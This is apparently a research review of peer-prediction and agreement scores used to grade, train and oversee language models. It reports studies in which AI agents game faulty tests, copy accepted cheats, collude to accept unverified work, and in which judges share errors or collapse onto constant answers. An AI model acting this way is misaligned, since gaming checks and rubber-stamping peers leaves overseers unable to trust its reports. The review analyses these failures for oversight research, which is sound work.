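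A judge that sees a finished answer seems to accept it too easily. Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The same model could solve 93% of these problems by itself. The judge also needs to be able to do the task. On programming problems, writing an answer first helped the larger judges but slightly worsened the results of a small one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

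Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer and accepted only a match. Over two rounds of training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This is again output agreement, between a writer and a judge that work separately. If training also changes the judge, the two could in principle drift towards a constant answer, as attempts did under majority voting, and two short rounds are too few to rule that out. In the repetition with Gemma, the judge was a separate Qwen3-4B that training left unchanged, so Gemma could not have had its answers accepted by answering 0 to everything.

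## Language models scored by peer prediction

A score can rank honest answers above deceptive ones and still fail to keep a model honest once the model trains on it. Zhou's judge, for example, accepted far more wrong answers after a model had trained on its verdicts. Something similar would happen if an exam board ranked essays by length because longer essays tend to be better. The ranking would work reasonably well until students found out and padded their essays.

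Some researchers only scored answers from fixed models, and others trained a model once on scores they had already calculated. A few let models adjust to the score repeatedly. Only this last kind of test lets a model find answers that score well without being honest.

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat good ranking and resistance to manipulation as separate requirements. On peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, they found that language-model judges agreed best with human ratings but could be manipulated. Scores that estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another, were harder to manipulate.

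Editing an answer without learning anything new about the task cannot increase its mutual information with an independent answer to the same task. However, the scoring program can only estimate mutual information. If its estimate is always within ε of the true value, no edit can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. Xu and colleagues warn that ε may be large for unfamiliar kinds of text. Their tests used fixed edits, such as adding filler sentences or making every claim more extreme. Training a model on these scores would produce many more kinds of edits and reinforce any that exploited the program's errors.

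### How well one answer predicts another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict other answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The researchers then repeat three steps for each pair of participants:

1. They make one participant the source and the other the target.
2. A third model, the expert, calculates the probability of the target's exact answer, first without the source's answer and then with it.
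3. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The expert can be much smaller than the participants, and it never has to decide whether an answer is right.

In the candy game, an expert who knows the prior estimates a 0.45 chance that an honest target will say M. The estimate rises to 0.589 if the source says M and falls to 0.336 if the source says G. A kid who holds M therefore expects to score about +0.04 for saying M and −0.09 for saying G. A kid who holds G expects +0.03 for saying G and −0.10 for saying M.

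Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all the participants and experts share one prior. Under that assumption, it is an equilibrium for participants to answer honestly and experts to report honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. Swapping the labels can give the same score, because an expert who knows about the swap can still use the reports. The theorem also assumes that a deceptive participant starts from its own answer and transforms it, so it doesn't cover participants who coordinate on some other feature of the question, like the kids who reported pumpkins.

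Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem allows different priors, provided that the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from one population and don't differ too wildly. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. This requires both the number of participants and the number of experts to be at least:

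(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, L₀ limits how far two models' log-probabilities can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The formula requires many participants and experts. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, a question with four possible answers needs about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If the answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, as in one of the paper's examples, it needs about 1.6 million of each. An ε of 0.1 is not very strict, since a liar in the candy game loses only about 0.13. Fewer models may well be enough in practice, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one. But Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results are evidence about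 the method but hardly about the theorem.

### Small experts and large participants

In most of their experiments, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer helpfully and others to give false but convincing answers, then checked whether the scores ranked the helpful copies higher. The participant models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the expert models had 135 million to 7 billion.

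The method worked better when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Language models that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness is much more useful than a lying one, while a capable juror can work out most of the answer without either.

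That explanation is plausible, but the trend is uneven. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions if the expert was a model from the same family with 0.5 billion parameters, 44% if it had 3 billion, and 74% if it had 7 billion.

Nor does the story explain what happened when Qiu and colleagues compared the scores with the correctness of the answers. The table gives the correlations:

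| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, the correlation between score and correctness became negative, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A capable expert's lesser need for the source's answer doesn't explain this, because that alone should only shrink the correlation towards zero. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, but −0.56 across general-knowledge subjects.

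Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. That seems sensible, but it means the method needs a small answer key after all.

Honest answers might score well only because they resemble one another and outnumber the deceptive ones. To check this, Qiu and colleagues used three model families with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and small experts kept their advantage. They also kept it with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. This deception is more realistic than deception that follows a prompt, but the model had learned to please human raters and had never been trained against a peer prediction score.

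### When most of the models deceive

Qiu and colleagues scored groups of four Llama models in which one, two or three were deceptive, but they never trained a group with a deceptive majority. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four models deceived. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two deceived, and the results were mixed when three did.

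Even if the deceptive models score higher, an honest model wouldn't necessarily gain by joining them. Qiu and colleagues therefore also compared each model's score with what it would have earned if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. With the small expert, honesty was the better choice overall, however many of the other models deceived. This is encouraging because it is close to what an equilibrium requires.

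These deceivers had not coordinated, though. Each made up its own falsehoods, so one falsehood was little help in predicting another. If they had agreed on the same false answers, the expert could easily have predicted each from the others. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover models that deceive alone and that collusion remains an open problem.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

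In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a language model, the critic, to decide whether two texts are about the same source, such as the same news article. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the critic accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs that it accepts. This is essentially Correlated Agreement, with the critic's verdict in place of an exact match.

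They prefer this measure to one based on logarithms because high values can be certified with fewer samples. With a logarithmic measure, the amount of information that anyone can safely certify grows, in the worst case, only with the logarithm of the sample size, so each further unit requires several times as many samples. The same-source score can't exceed 1, and a moderate sample is enough to certify values close to that maximum.

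Robertson and Koyejo tested ranking on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to follow about 30 strategies, some faithful and others lazy or misleading. They measured how often a pair of faithful texts outscored a pair with one faithful and one lazy or misleading text. Chance would give a rate of 0.5. With the same-source score, the rate was 0.70 to 0.77 on the translations and summaries but only 0.54 on the peer reviews.

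They altered the texts in four ways that left the content unchanged, to test whether simple tricks would disrupt the ranking. The results below are for summaries of Reddit posts, scored with a judge that could see the original post. The log-probability score has the same form as Qiu and colleagues' score.

| Alteration | Same-source score | Log-probability score | Quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|
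| None | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Changing the case of every fifth letter | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Adding formatting tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Padding with a row of X's | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Inserting short codes throughout | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The ranking held, but the incentive looks worse because all four alterations raised the average same-source score, by 0.03 to 0.11 points. The log-probability score rose by 0.21 on average. Training on these scores would therefore give a model some incentive to add such patterns, at least if its peers did the same. Robertson and Koyejo didn't train any models, so the extent to which a model would do this is unknown.

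The peer reviews show another weakness of the same-source score. Faithful reviews averaged 0.90 and lazy ones 0.89, while reviews by real people averaged only 0.82. A review can mention enough details to identify the paper without containing much thought. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a model that deliberately adds such details to raise its score. They note that the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this strategy, because it adds shared material instead of merely transforming what a model knows. They describe the result as a measure of shared information, not correctness.

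### One round of training

Qiu and colleagues trained a model on their peer prediction scores only once. They first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. To repair it, they had four copies of the original model answer a large set of questions, and instructed one of the copies to deceive. An expert model with just 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then made 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring one.

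After training on pairs chosen by peer prediction scores, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. It recovered less when a direct judge chose the pairs, even a judge with 7 billion parameters. The same peer prediction training barely changed an ordinary Llama model, so the method seems better at undoing deception than at making a model more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues overstate their result when they take the recovery as a sign that peer prediction is "robust against optimization pressure". They collected and scored all the answers before training began, and three of the four participants were honest. The model learned to imitate the better answers in this fixed collection and got no scores for new answers of its own, so it had no chance to discover one that fooled the expert. A stronger test would start with a deceptive majority and repeat the whole cycle many times with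 new answers from the trained models.

### Judges that learn from one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* proposes Peer Elicitation Games, a method that uses repeated play. A generator answers questions, and several other models, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. The determinant-based rule scores each discriminator by comparing its labels with those of the others. After each round, without any change to the models' parameters, the discriminators shift their probabilities towards labels that score higher, and the generator shifts towards answers that fit the majority's judgment.

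The experiment used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each and ran for ten rounds. On MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, the majority vote was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best rival method. On harder school science questions, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA, which has very difficult science questions with four options each, the majority vote was right 22.5% of the time, which was better than the rival methods but below the 25% expected from random guessing.

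The discriminators' scores moved much closer together. On MMLU, the three discriminators started at 42%, 46% and 63% and all finished at about 68% or 69%. Since they all ended above the best starting score, they can't simply have copied the strongest one.

It is less clear that the determinant rule caused this result. The obvious comparison is a method that rewards the same three discriminators simply for agreeing with one another, and none of the rival methods did that. The experiment shows that cooperative models can pool what they know over ten rounds, but it did not include a discriminator that tried to deceive.

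The paper also proves that the discriminators converge on truthful reporting, but the proof only covers strategies within a small distance of a truthful reference strategy. The paper suggests enforcing this limit by starting from a model that is already truthful and restricting how far it can move. Always saying "correct" is an equilibrium of the determinant rule, and so is swapping the labels. The restriction excludes both before learning starts, so the proof assumes much of what one would want it to show.

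The proof also relies on an assumption that the determinant rule doesn't satisfy. It assumes that, near the truth, the expected payment is a concave function of a discriminator's strategy, so that each further step towards honesty earns no more than the one before. With two labels, the rule's expected payment is proportional to f² × g², where f describes the discriminator's strategy and g its peer's. Both run from −1 (swapped labels) to 1 (honesty), as in the candy game. Because f² is convex, each step towards honesty near the truth earns more than the one before.

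The conclusion may still hold in this simple case, and from a much wider range of starting points. If f and g are both even slightly above zero, each discriminator keeps gaining by becoming more honest until it is fully honest. If both start below zero, the same process leads to swapped labels. If both are exactly zero, neither discriminator gains by changing.

This argument fails if the discriminators can agree on an easier feature, such as the length of an answer. The paper's theory rules that out by assuming that their judgments are independent once the truth is known, on the grounds that the models run separately. But models that run separately can still share misconceptions. Two of the three discriminators came from the Qwen family, and one of those was the same model as the generator.

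Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models together. In each of five passes through a set of maths problems, the models answered in turn, and each could read the answers before its own. The last answer was taken as the group's. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the set of problems.

This experiment trained the models together repeatedly, but they didn't compete for a peer prediction score. Each model trained on its own answer, and the score only set how much weight that answer had. An answer that helped to predict the group's answer had less weight. With the settings in the paper, a score of +3 gives a weight of 0.27 and a score of −3 gives 0.73. No model was rewarded for raising its score, so the experiment can't show whether such a reward would keep models honest.

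### A truth serum against flattery

The most direct test of repeated optimisation concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on true-or-false questions in which a user also gave an opinion. At each step, the model answered one question 64 times, each time also predicting how many people would say "true". The Bayesian truth serum scored the 64 responses against one another, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. Because the model kept producing new answers for scoring, it could have learned to exploit the reward.

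Before training, the model changed 23% of its answers when the user stated an opinion. Afterwards it changed 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These figures come from one training run and 100 test questions. Training on the correct answers gave similar results, as did a simpler method that used labelled examples and about one eightieth of the computation.

The truth serum ought to discourage flattery for the same reason it discourages lying about candy. When the other kids are honest, a kid who holds G expects to lose points by saying M, even if a user insists on M. Mytsyk and colleagues prove a general version of this for large groups whose predictions are accurate. They add that scoring honest answers higher does not prove that training will make a model less sycophantic.

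The truth serum depends on accurate predictions of how common each answer will be. If 90% of responses echo the user but the model predicts 70%, an echo gets an information score of ln(0.9/0.7) = +0.25 and a dissenting answer gets ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10, so training favours the echo. Once the predictions reach 90%, both score zero. Predictions that were too low at the start may explain why sycophancy rose at first in four of the five runs that used some part of the truth serum, though single runs can't rule out chance.

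The researchers also tried other rewards on the same model:

| Reward | Change in answers altered under pressure | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 points | +13 points |
| Information score only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Prediction score only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Correct answers | −18 points | +17 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 points | +14 points |
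| Robust truth serum | +11 points | −13 points |
| Robust truth serum, fixed total payment | 0 points | −5 points |

In these results, a stronger theoretical guarantee didn't mean a larger effect. The robust truth serum has the strongest guarantee, because honesty is a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more, yet neither version significantly reduced sycophancy. The Peer Truth Serum has a weaker guarantee and worked well. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that rewarding rarer answers more is what matters. But they can't explain why the prediction score alone, which doesn't depend on the model's answer, had nearly as large an effect as the full reward. They mention that the prompt, which promised a reward for answers more common than expected, may have discouraged the model from simply agreeing. If so, part of the improvement may come from the instructions, much as telling people that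 truth pays changed their answers whatever the formula paid.

Two runs collapsed onto a single answer. One used the information score alone, and the other used the full truth serum on a different model, Phi-3. Under majority voting, such a collapse receives the full reward. Under the truth serum, unanimous responses with matching predictions all receive zero reward, and because there is no difference between them, training cannot move the model out of that state.

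The sycophancy measure did not detect the collapse, because a model that always answers "true" never changes its answer under pressure. The collapse showed only in the accuracy, which fell to about 50%. For Phi-3, the researchers used the correct answers to pick a version from before the collapse. Three other models showed no significant improvement on the same questions, although one of them had little sycophancy to begin with.

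All 64 responses came from one model, so the game had no separate players. Mytsyk and colleagues did not test models with different interests, or a model that could gain by deceiving the others. Their reward also favours what a model already believes. If it believes a myth, training will teach it to repeat the myth, even to a user who knows better.

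## What the evidence predicts for AI systems that oversee other AI systems

An overseer is an AI system that grades, checks or monitors the output of another AI system. Language models already do a lot of this work, including grading benchmarks, filtering training text, supplying rewards and watching deployed systems (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). Often nobody has an answer key, so the operator asks a second overseer and treats agreement as a sign that the first was right. If the operator turns that agreement into a score and uses it to train or select overseers, this is label-free elicitation with models in place of graders.

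The experiments that come closest to this either used samples from one model or ran a few models for ten rounds. Any prediction about separate overseers is therefore an inference from candy players, learning algorithms and maths models, and it depends on five premises:

- Overseers respond to the score.
- They interact repeatedly, or remember earlier rounds.
- Checking costs them something.
- Their errors are independent.
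- Instructions and earlier training do not override the score.

If the premises about score, memory, cost and training all hold, overseers rewarded for agreeing should drift towards approving everything, much as the candy players drifted towards saying M. Independence also matters because, without it, even perfectly honest overseers can agree on something false.

### Whether overseers respond to the score

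A score can reach a language model through training that changes its parameters, a record of past scores that the model reads, or a prompt that states the scoring rule. An operator who calculates agreement but only stores the results gives the overseers nothing to respond to. If she keeps the overseers that agree most and drops the rest, the group changes as in replicator dynamics, even though no individual model has learned anything.

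Maths models collapsed under majority voting, which leaves little doubt that training can make a model follow an agreement score. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence on prompts. It put open questions to 16 models and 301 people, such as asking them to name any city or colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others would earn a reward for matching another participant's answer or for giving a different one. The models had no memory of earlier questions and could not communicate.

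| Share of pairs giving the same answer | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models changed their answers to match each other. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when any positive number would do, and 78.8% when they were rewarded for matching. People in the candy game needed several rounds to find a common answer, but language models can often find one immediately.

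The "reward" was only a sentence in the prompt, so the models may have been following an instruction to match. Not all of them responded to the reward, either. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself more than 90% of the time under all three conditions, and Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%). The models also didn't have to say anything they believed to be false in order to match, since no city is the right answer, whereas an overseer that has just found a bug would have to.

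### Memory and repetition

Players in the candy experiment stayed with the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds. Many AI overseers have no such shared history, because the operator calls a fresh copy of the model for each item. Others keep a running transcript, and there is now some direct evidence about them.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). In each episode, two agents each check a Python function for bugs, exchange short messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, the record of everything it did. But a log runs to at least 2,000 characters and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must reject.

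Each agent earns 10 points when it correctly judges whether the other did its task right. Accepting usually earns more than rejecting, so the reward encourages agents to break the rule against accepting unverified work. According to Cahyono, Shi and colleagues found that agents came to accept each other's unverified work in 94% of runs across 10 models. Some pairs openly agreed to do so, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

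To find out what keeps the habit going, Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents for each of three models, all of which had accepted each other's work twice. Cahyono saved each pair's history and resumed it several times under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
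|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty for accepting unverified work | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the reward, replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped the pair from both accepting, because the new agent always rejected. The experienced agent still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the time in the three models. With the reward on, the new agent learned to accept too. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, the pair went back to both accepting sooner than two fresh agents would have learned to do so.

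The habit ended as soon as full checking became possible. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and planted 45 pieces of faulty work for each model. Experienced agents running on two of the models accepted none of the faulty pieces, and those running on the third accepted two.

This is evidence about skipped checking. It does not test peer prediction, because the reward depended on correct verdicts rather than agreement. "Collusion" is also a strong word for what the agents did. They learned that a summary was usually good enough, and they could satisfy the rule only by rejecting everything. Their behaviour with full logs suggests that they still cared about faults.

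The finding that carries over to other overseers is that memory preserved a habit after the reward for it was gone. The habit may persist less often in agents in general, since Cahyono resumed only pairs that had formed it within ten episodes. The agents could also see their entire history, and a system that stores short summaries might forget more.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

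An agent with no memories of its own can still learn from reading what other agents did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

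In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

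Cheating spread among AI agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. A visible cheat shows an agent a working method and suggests that cheating is tolerated. Vaid separated these two effects by showing the same cheat under different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, so many agents copied the method even without a sign that cheating was tolerated.

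There were exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference on a new problem (39% cheated, compared with 32% without it).

Vaid's agents did the work rather than judging it, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy. If anything, an overseer needs less help to copy a bad approval than a programmer needs to copy a cheat, since approving takes one word. But none of the agents in these experiments had to approve work that looked wrong, and some models might be reluctant to do so.

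### What checking costs

A grader gets tired of reading essays, but it isn't obvious that anything similar happens to a language model. A model gives something up by checking only if the operator sets the task up that way, for example by limiting its time, penalising long answers, or rewarding it for other work it could do instead.

Operators often have reason to impose such limits because proper checks are expensive. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that work can look complete on the page but not match the state of the files or systems it describes. To detect a mismatch, the judge has to reread the files, query the system or rerun the critical steps. A judge that can't do this relies on its prior assumptions.

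*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models will give up points for a check that mainly benefits another agent. An agent could earn points on its own question, or give up those points, plus a fee, to reveal a hidden hazard that threatened its partner. In one version, a scripted partner guaranteed that the check would succeed. A successful check earned the pair 1 point to share, but the checking agent gave up 0.35 points of its own earnings plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gained by checking only if it received more than 45% of the shared point.

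GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation almost exactly. It never checked when doing so would lose it 0.05 points, and always checked when doing so would gain it 0.05. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking lost it points, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and their written reasons sometimes mentioned the partner's safety.

Fable was less generous when both agents were live models and no script guaranteed success. It checked in 56% of cases with no fee and in 6% with a fee of 0.15. Sol's rate fell from 98.9% to 4.4% as the fee rose from 0.15 to 0.40. Malenfant's game rewarded good outcomes rather than agreement, so these figures show how models respond to a fee for checking. That response depends heavily on the model and on whether it can expect the check to help.

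The inference can hold even without this premise. When checking takes effort, overseers have more reason to approve everything or agree superficially. But even when checking takes no effort, relying on a shared cue can score higher than checking, as judging essays by length scored higher than reading them carefully.

### Whether overseers make the same mistakes

The premise of independence is in the most trouble. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain. Their measure, called CAPA, is:

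CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Two graders who each judge 80% of essays correctly should agree on 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, their CAPA is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. (The full version uses the probability that a model gives to each option instead of only its final answer.)

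Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of this was deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was 41% accurate and the Llama model was 51% accurate.

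Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure on more than 350 models. It measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

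These numbers overstate the problem a little. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who have never met would often pick the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. However, if both of an operator's overseers choose the same tempting wrong answer, she still can't rely on one to catch the other's error.

Newer judges look much the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without explanations and so might be expected to make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied a panel of nine judges from seven model families.

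| Measure | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option when two models are wrong, first leaderboard (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| Same, second leaderboard (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% |
| Language-model verdicts that repeat Jev's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 96% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a nine-judge majority (Kohli) | 72% | about 94% |

Kohli also translates the overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes are worth

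k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges hardly helps, since the formula can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is good but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges were together worth 3.5 independent votes, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed does not remove their shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. That panel still beat each of its members, whereas Kohli's best single judge did at least as well as the panel. Panels can therefore be useful, but their value does not grow in proportion to their size.

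Human labels are an imperfect standard here. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the language models mostly gave lower grades than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

### Why agreement scores reward shared mistakes

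Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two overseers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two overseers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 4% of the time. This rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. In this example, making the overseers more accurate helps much more than making them slightly more diverse.

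The researchers found something similar in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's judgment from its yes-or-no answer and from probes, which are simple classifiers that work on the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

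For the yes-or-no answers, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false on three of the datasets, and less than 3% were false on a fourth. These models answered without reasoning first, so overseers that work through a problem may do better.

An agreement score makes the problem worse because it rewards shared errors. In the example of the two graders, half the essays deserve to pass, and each grader is right on 80% of all essays. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, they agree on 0.68 + 0.32ρ of the essays, and their Correlated Agreement score is 0.18 + 0.32ρ. With accuracy fixed at 80%, they score 0.18 if their errors are independent, about 0.30 if the correlation is 0.36, and 0.50 if their errors are identical.

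Now suppose that the two graders make identical errors and one learns to avoid all of hers. She now agrees with her partner on only 80% of the essays, so her score drops from 0.50 to 0.30. Training on that score would push her back towards the old mistakes. This doesn't contradict the proof by Qiu and colleagues that honesty is an equilibrium of their score. Before she improved, she had no better judgment to report. Now she has two signals, her own view of the essay and her knowledge of what her partner will write, and she scores higher by reporting what her partner will write.

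Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask both overseers about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both overseers accept both claims, they must share an error. On the three harder datasets, this test showed that at least 2% to 11% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false.

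The test misses a pair of overseers who both accept the false claim and both reject the true one, because their verdicts look exactly like correct ones with the labels "true" and "false" swapped. For the same reason, a payment rule cannot distinguish honest kids from kids who swap M and G.

Giving a judge different evidence from the worker may help more than using a different model as the judge. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a judge helps most when it reads evidence that the worker did not use, because two models that rely on the same outdated document will tend to give the same outdated answer.

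### Whether instructions and earlier training hold

Vaid's agents all had instructions not to cheat, but most cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

Instructions can also work well. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Telling people that the truth pays has a similar weakness, since they have reason to stop believing it when their payments show otherwise.

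Some cues influence judges even without a reward for following them. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Sometimes the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight then graded the same texts lower. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers tested a warning to ignore the earlier score on one model and one task, and it did not reduce the effect.

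Part of the drop may come from the word "revision" rather than the number. Judges also don't follow every cue. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) mentions evidence that judges given a wrong reference answer often ignore it. Still, an earlier score in the prompt is an easy shared signal, and an agreement score would reward judges for following it.

Earlier training is the more promising defence, judging by Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments and Fable 5's willingness to check even when checking left it worse off. But models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

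None of these experiments changed the models' parameters either, as further training would. A model that resists temptation in a prompt may stop resisting it after thousands of training updates towards agreement. Some of the maths models trained on majority votes improved for hundreds of steps before they collapsed. Wiping an agent's memory removed the habits in Cahyono's experiment, but it would not remove a habit that training had put into the parameters.

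### Which outcome to expect

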